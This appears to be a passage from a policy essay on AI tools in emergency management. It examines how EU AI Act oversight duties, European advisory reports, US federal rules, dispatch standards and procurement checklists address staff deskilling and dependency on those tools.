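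Awareness may not achieve much. In the spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues, most students who had only been warned still missed the aid's first failure. A provider might try to meet Article 14's awareness requirement with an on-screen notice, but the evidence suggests that this would not be enough.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Authority matters because staff who are ordered to follow the computer, as London's ambulance dispatchers were in 1992, cannot oversee it, however skilled they are.

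Article 26 does not explicitly require a competent overseer to be able to do the task without the tool, or require anyone to check whether the overseer stays competent. If an authority appoints an officer with twenty years' experience in December 2027 and she can no longer judge a plan in 2033, the wording of the article does not require the authority to find out.

The duty could also be read more strictly. It presumably lasts as long as the authority uses the tool, and an officer who can't recognise a bad recommendation is arguably not competent to oversee the tool. The authority would then need some way to check that officers can recognise bad recommendations, and a test with planted errors would be an obvious one. This argument seems reasonable, but no court has ruled on it because the duty does not yet apply.

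Even the stricter reading would protect only the skills needed for oversight, not the ability to write a plan by hand when the tool is down. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways for providers to make a system robust, but it doesn't require the town to keep anyone who can work on paper.

Guidance could fill these gaps but has not yet done so. The Commission's draft guidelines cover which systems are high-risk, and it plans separate guidelines on what providers and deployers must do. The technical standards were still overdue when the amendment passed. The planned guidelines or the standards could specify how often a deployer should reassess its overseers, and whether to do so with the tool switched off.

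Many crisis tools are not ready to meet the existing requirements. According to the academies' review, they often lack continuous risk assessment and proper documentation, and human oversight is "not consistently implemented or tested under stress". Its examples include damage mapping, chatbots that help write reports, and evacuation planning software. Some of these may not be classed as high-risk, and their makers would then have no legal duty to close the gaps.

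### Advice to the EU's crisis centre

The academies' review for the crisis centre ends with nine policy options, each with advantages and disadvantages, and leaves the choice to the Commission. Three of the options relate most directly to skill and dependency.

One option is to build AI literacy into the EU's existing civil protection courses and emergency exercises, so that staff can use the tools under pressure without trusting them too much or too little. This is better than a classroom course because people would use the tools in near-real conditions. The main drawback is that courses would need frequent updating. The option does not include practice without the tools, although an organiser who already has the staff and the scenario could switch them off for an hour at little extra cost.

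Another option is to develop common tests for crisis AI. The academies suggest starting with mature uses such as early warning and damage assessment, and comparing AI tools with conventional models and human experts. These tests would assess tools rather than staff, but if the experts worked through the same cases unaided, the results would also give authorities a baseline for unaided skill. The academies expect to need many different tests because crisis AI includes tools as different as flood forecasts and chatbots.

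The option on European autonomy addresses a different kind of dependency, on suppliers outside the EU. The academies worry that much of the data, software and computing behind crisis AI comes from these suppliers, which exposes authorities to vendor lock-in and gives them little control over standards. They suggest mapping these dependencies, buying jointly from European providers or partnerships, and requiring that crisis systems operate under European control. This would probably require a large investment and limit the choice of tools at first. It might protect the town if a foreign supplier withdrew its service, but an officer who cannot plan without AI would still be stuck if a European tool failed.

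The Commission's Chief Scientific Advisors published a separate six-page statement to accompany the review, *Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management* (Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues, 2025). They want a formal assessment of the risks of crisis AI, which Academia Europaea describes as a comparison between AI tools and other options for the same job. They also want an inventory of the tools that public agencies may already be using. The inventory would be valuable because nobody can look for skill loss among a tool's users without knowing who they are.

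Two more of the recommendations, as summarised on the disaster-risk website PreventionWeb, are to consider the opportunity cost of any AI tool and to train staff to operate both AI and non-AI tools in crises. For a small town, the money for planning software might otherwise pay for a second person on the night shift, who could also help when the software failed. The training recommendation is the closest any of the European advice comes to recommending practice at a manual fallback. However, "non-AI tools" could simply mean ordinary software, and an officer who can use a spreadsheet may still be unable to decide which street to evacuate. None of this advice is binding.

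### American rules and a buyer's checklist

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure that its operators have adequate training and assessment, and where practicable the AI must have a fail-safe that limits serious harm. The assessment requirement goes beyond Article 26, but its aim is to check that operators can handle the AI, and they could pass without being able to do the job without it. The memorandum does not bind the counties and cities that run most American operations centres and dispatch rooms.

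Professional standards matter more for dispatch rooms. NENA and APCO, the two main American associations for emergency communications, have a joint quality assurance standard under which centres review a sample of their calls. Centres that do this already have reviewers and a scoring method. To measure unaided skill, they would only need to score some calls that staff handled with the AI switched off, since reviews of ordinary calls show how well staff work with it.

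Local emergency managers have no equivalent, but they do have a checklist. Greenberg and Anderson asked the experts in the Aspen Digital workshops what an agency should consider before adopting an AI tool, and ranked 14 criteria by how often people mentioned them. Performance came first and cost second. The tenth criterion was whether the tool creates a long-term commitment or dependency, and how easily the agency could move away from it. Reliability came twelfth, and includes the question "If technology goes down, can my organization continue its functions?"

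These are the right questions, but a manager can answer the first reliably only by trying it. The London Ambulance Service's managers could have answered yes in good faith before New Year's Day 2017. It would be better to ask who would do each task by hand, how many people that would take on the worst night of the year, and when they last did it.

One of the report's other suggestions could make deskilling worse. Greenberg and Anderson recommend giving priority to AI that becomes part of daily business. This makes sense because people tend to abandon unfamiliar technology in a crisis. But staff also lose the most practice when they use a tool every day, so an agency that follows this advice needs to schedule some work without it.

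An agency should seek the supplier's help with deskilling and dependency before signing the contract. The contract could require the supplier to provide a training mode with deliberate errors, give notice before changing the underlying model, let the agency switch off full drafts while keeping the other features, and supply regular, readable copies of the agency's plans and records. A town with one emergency manager has little bargaining power, so it would do better to buy jointly with its neighbours or through the region.
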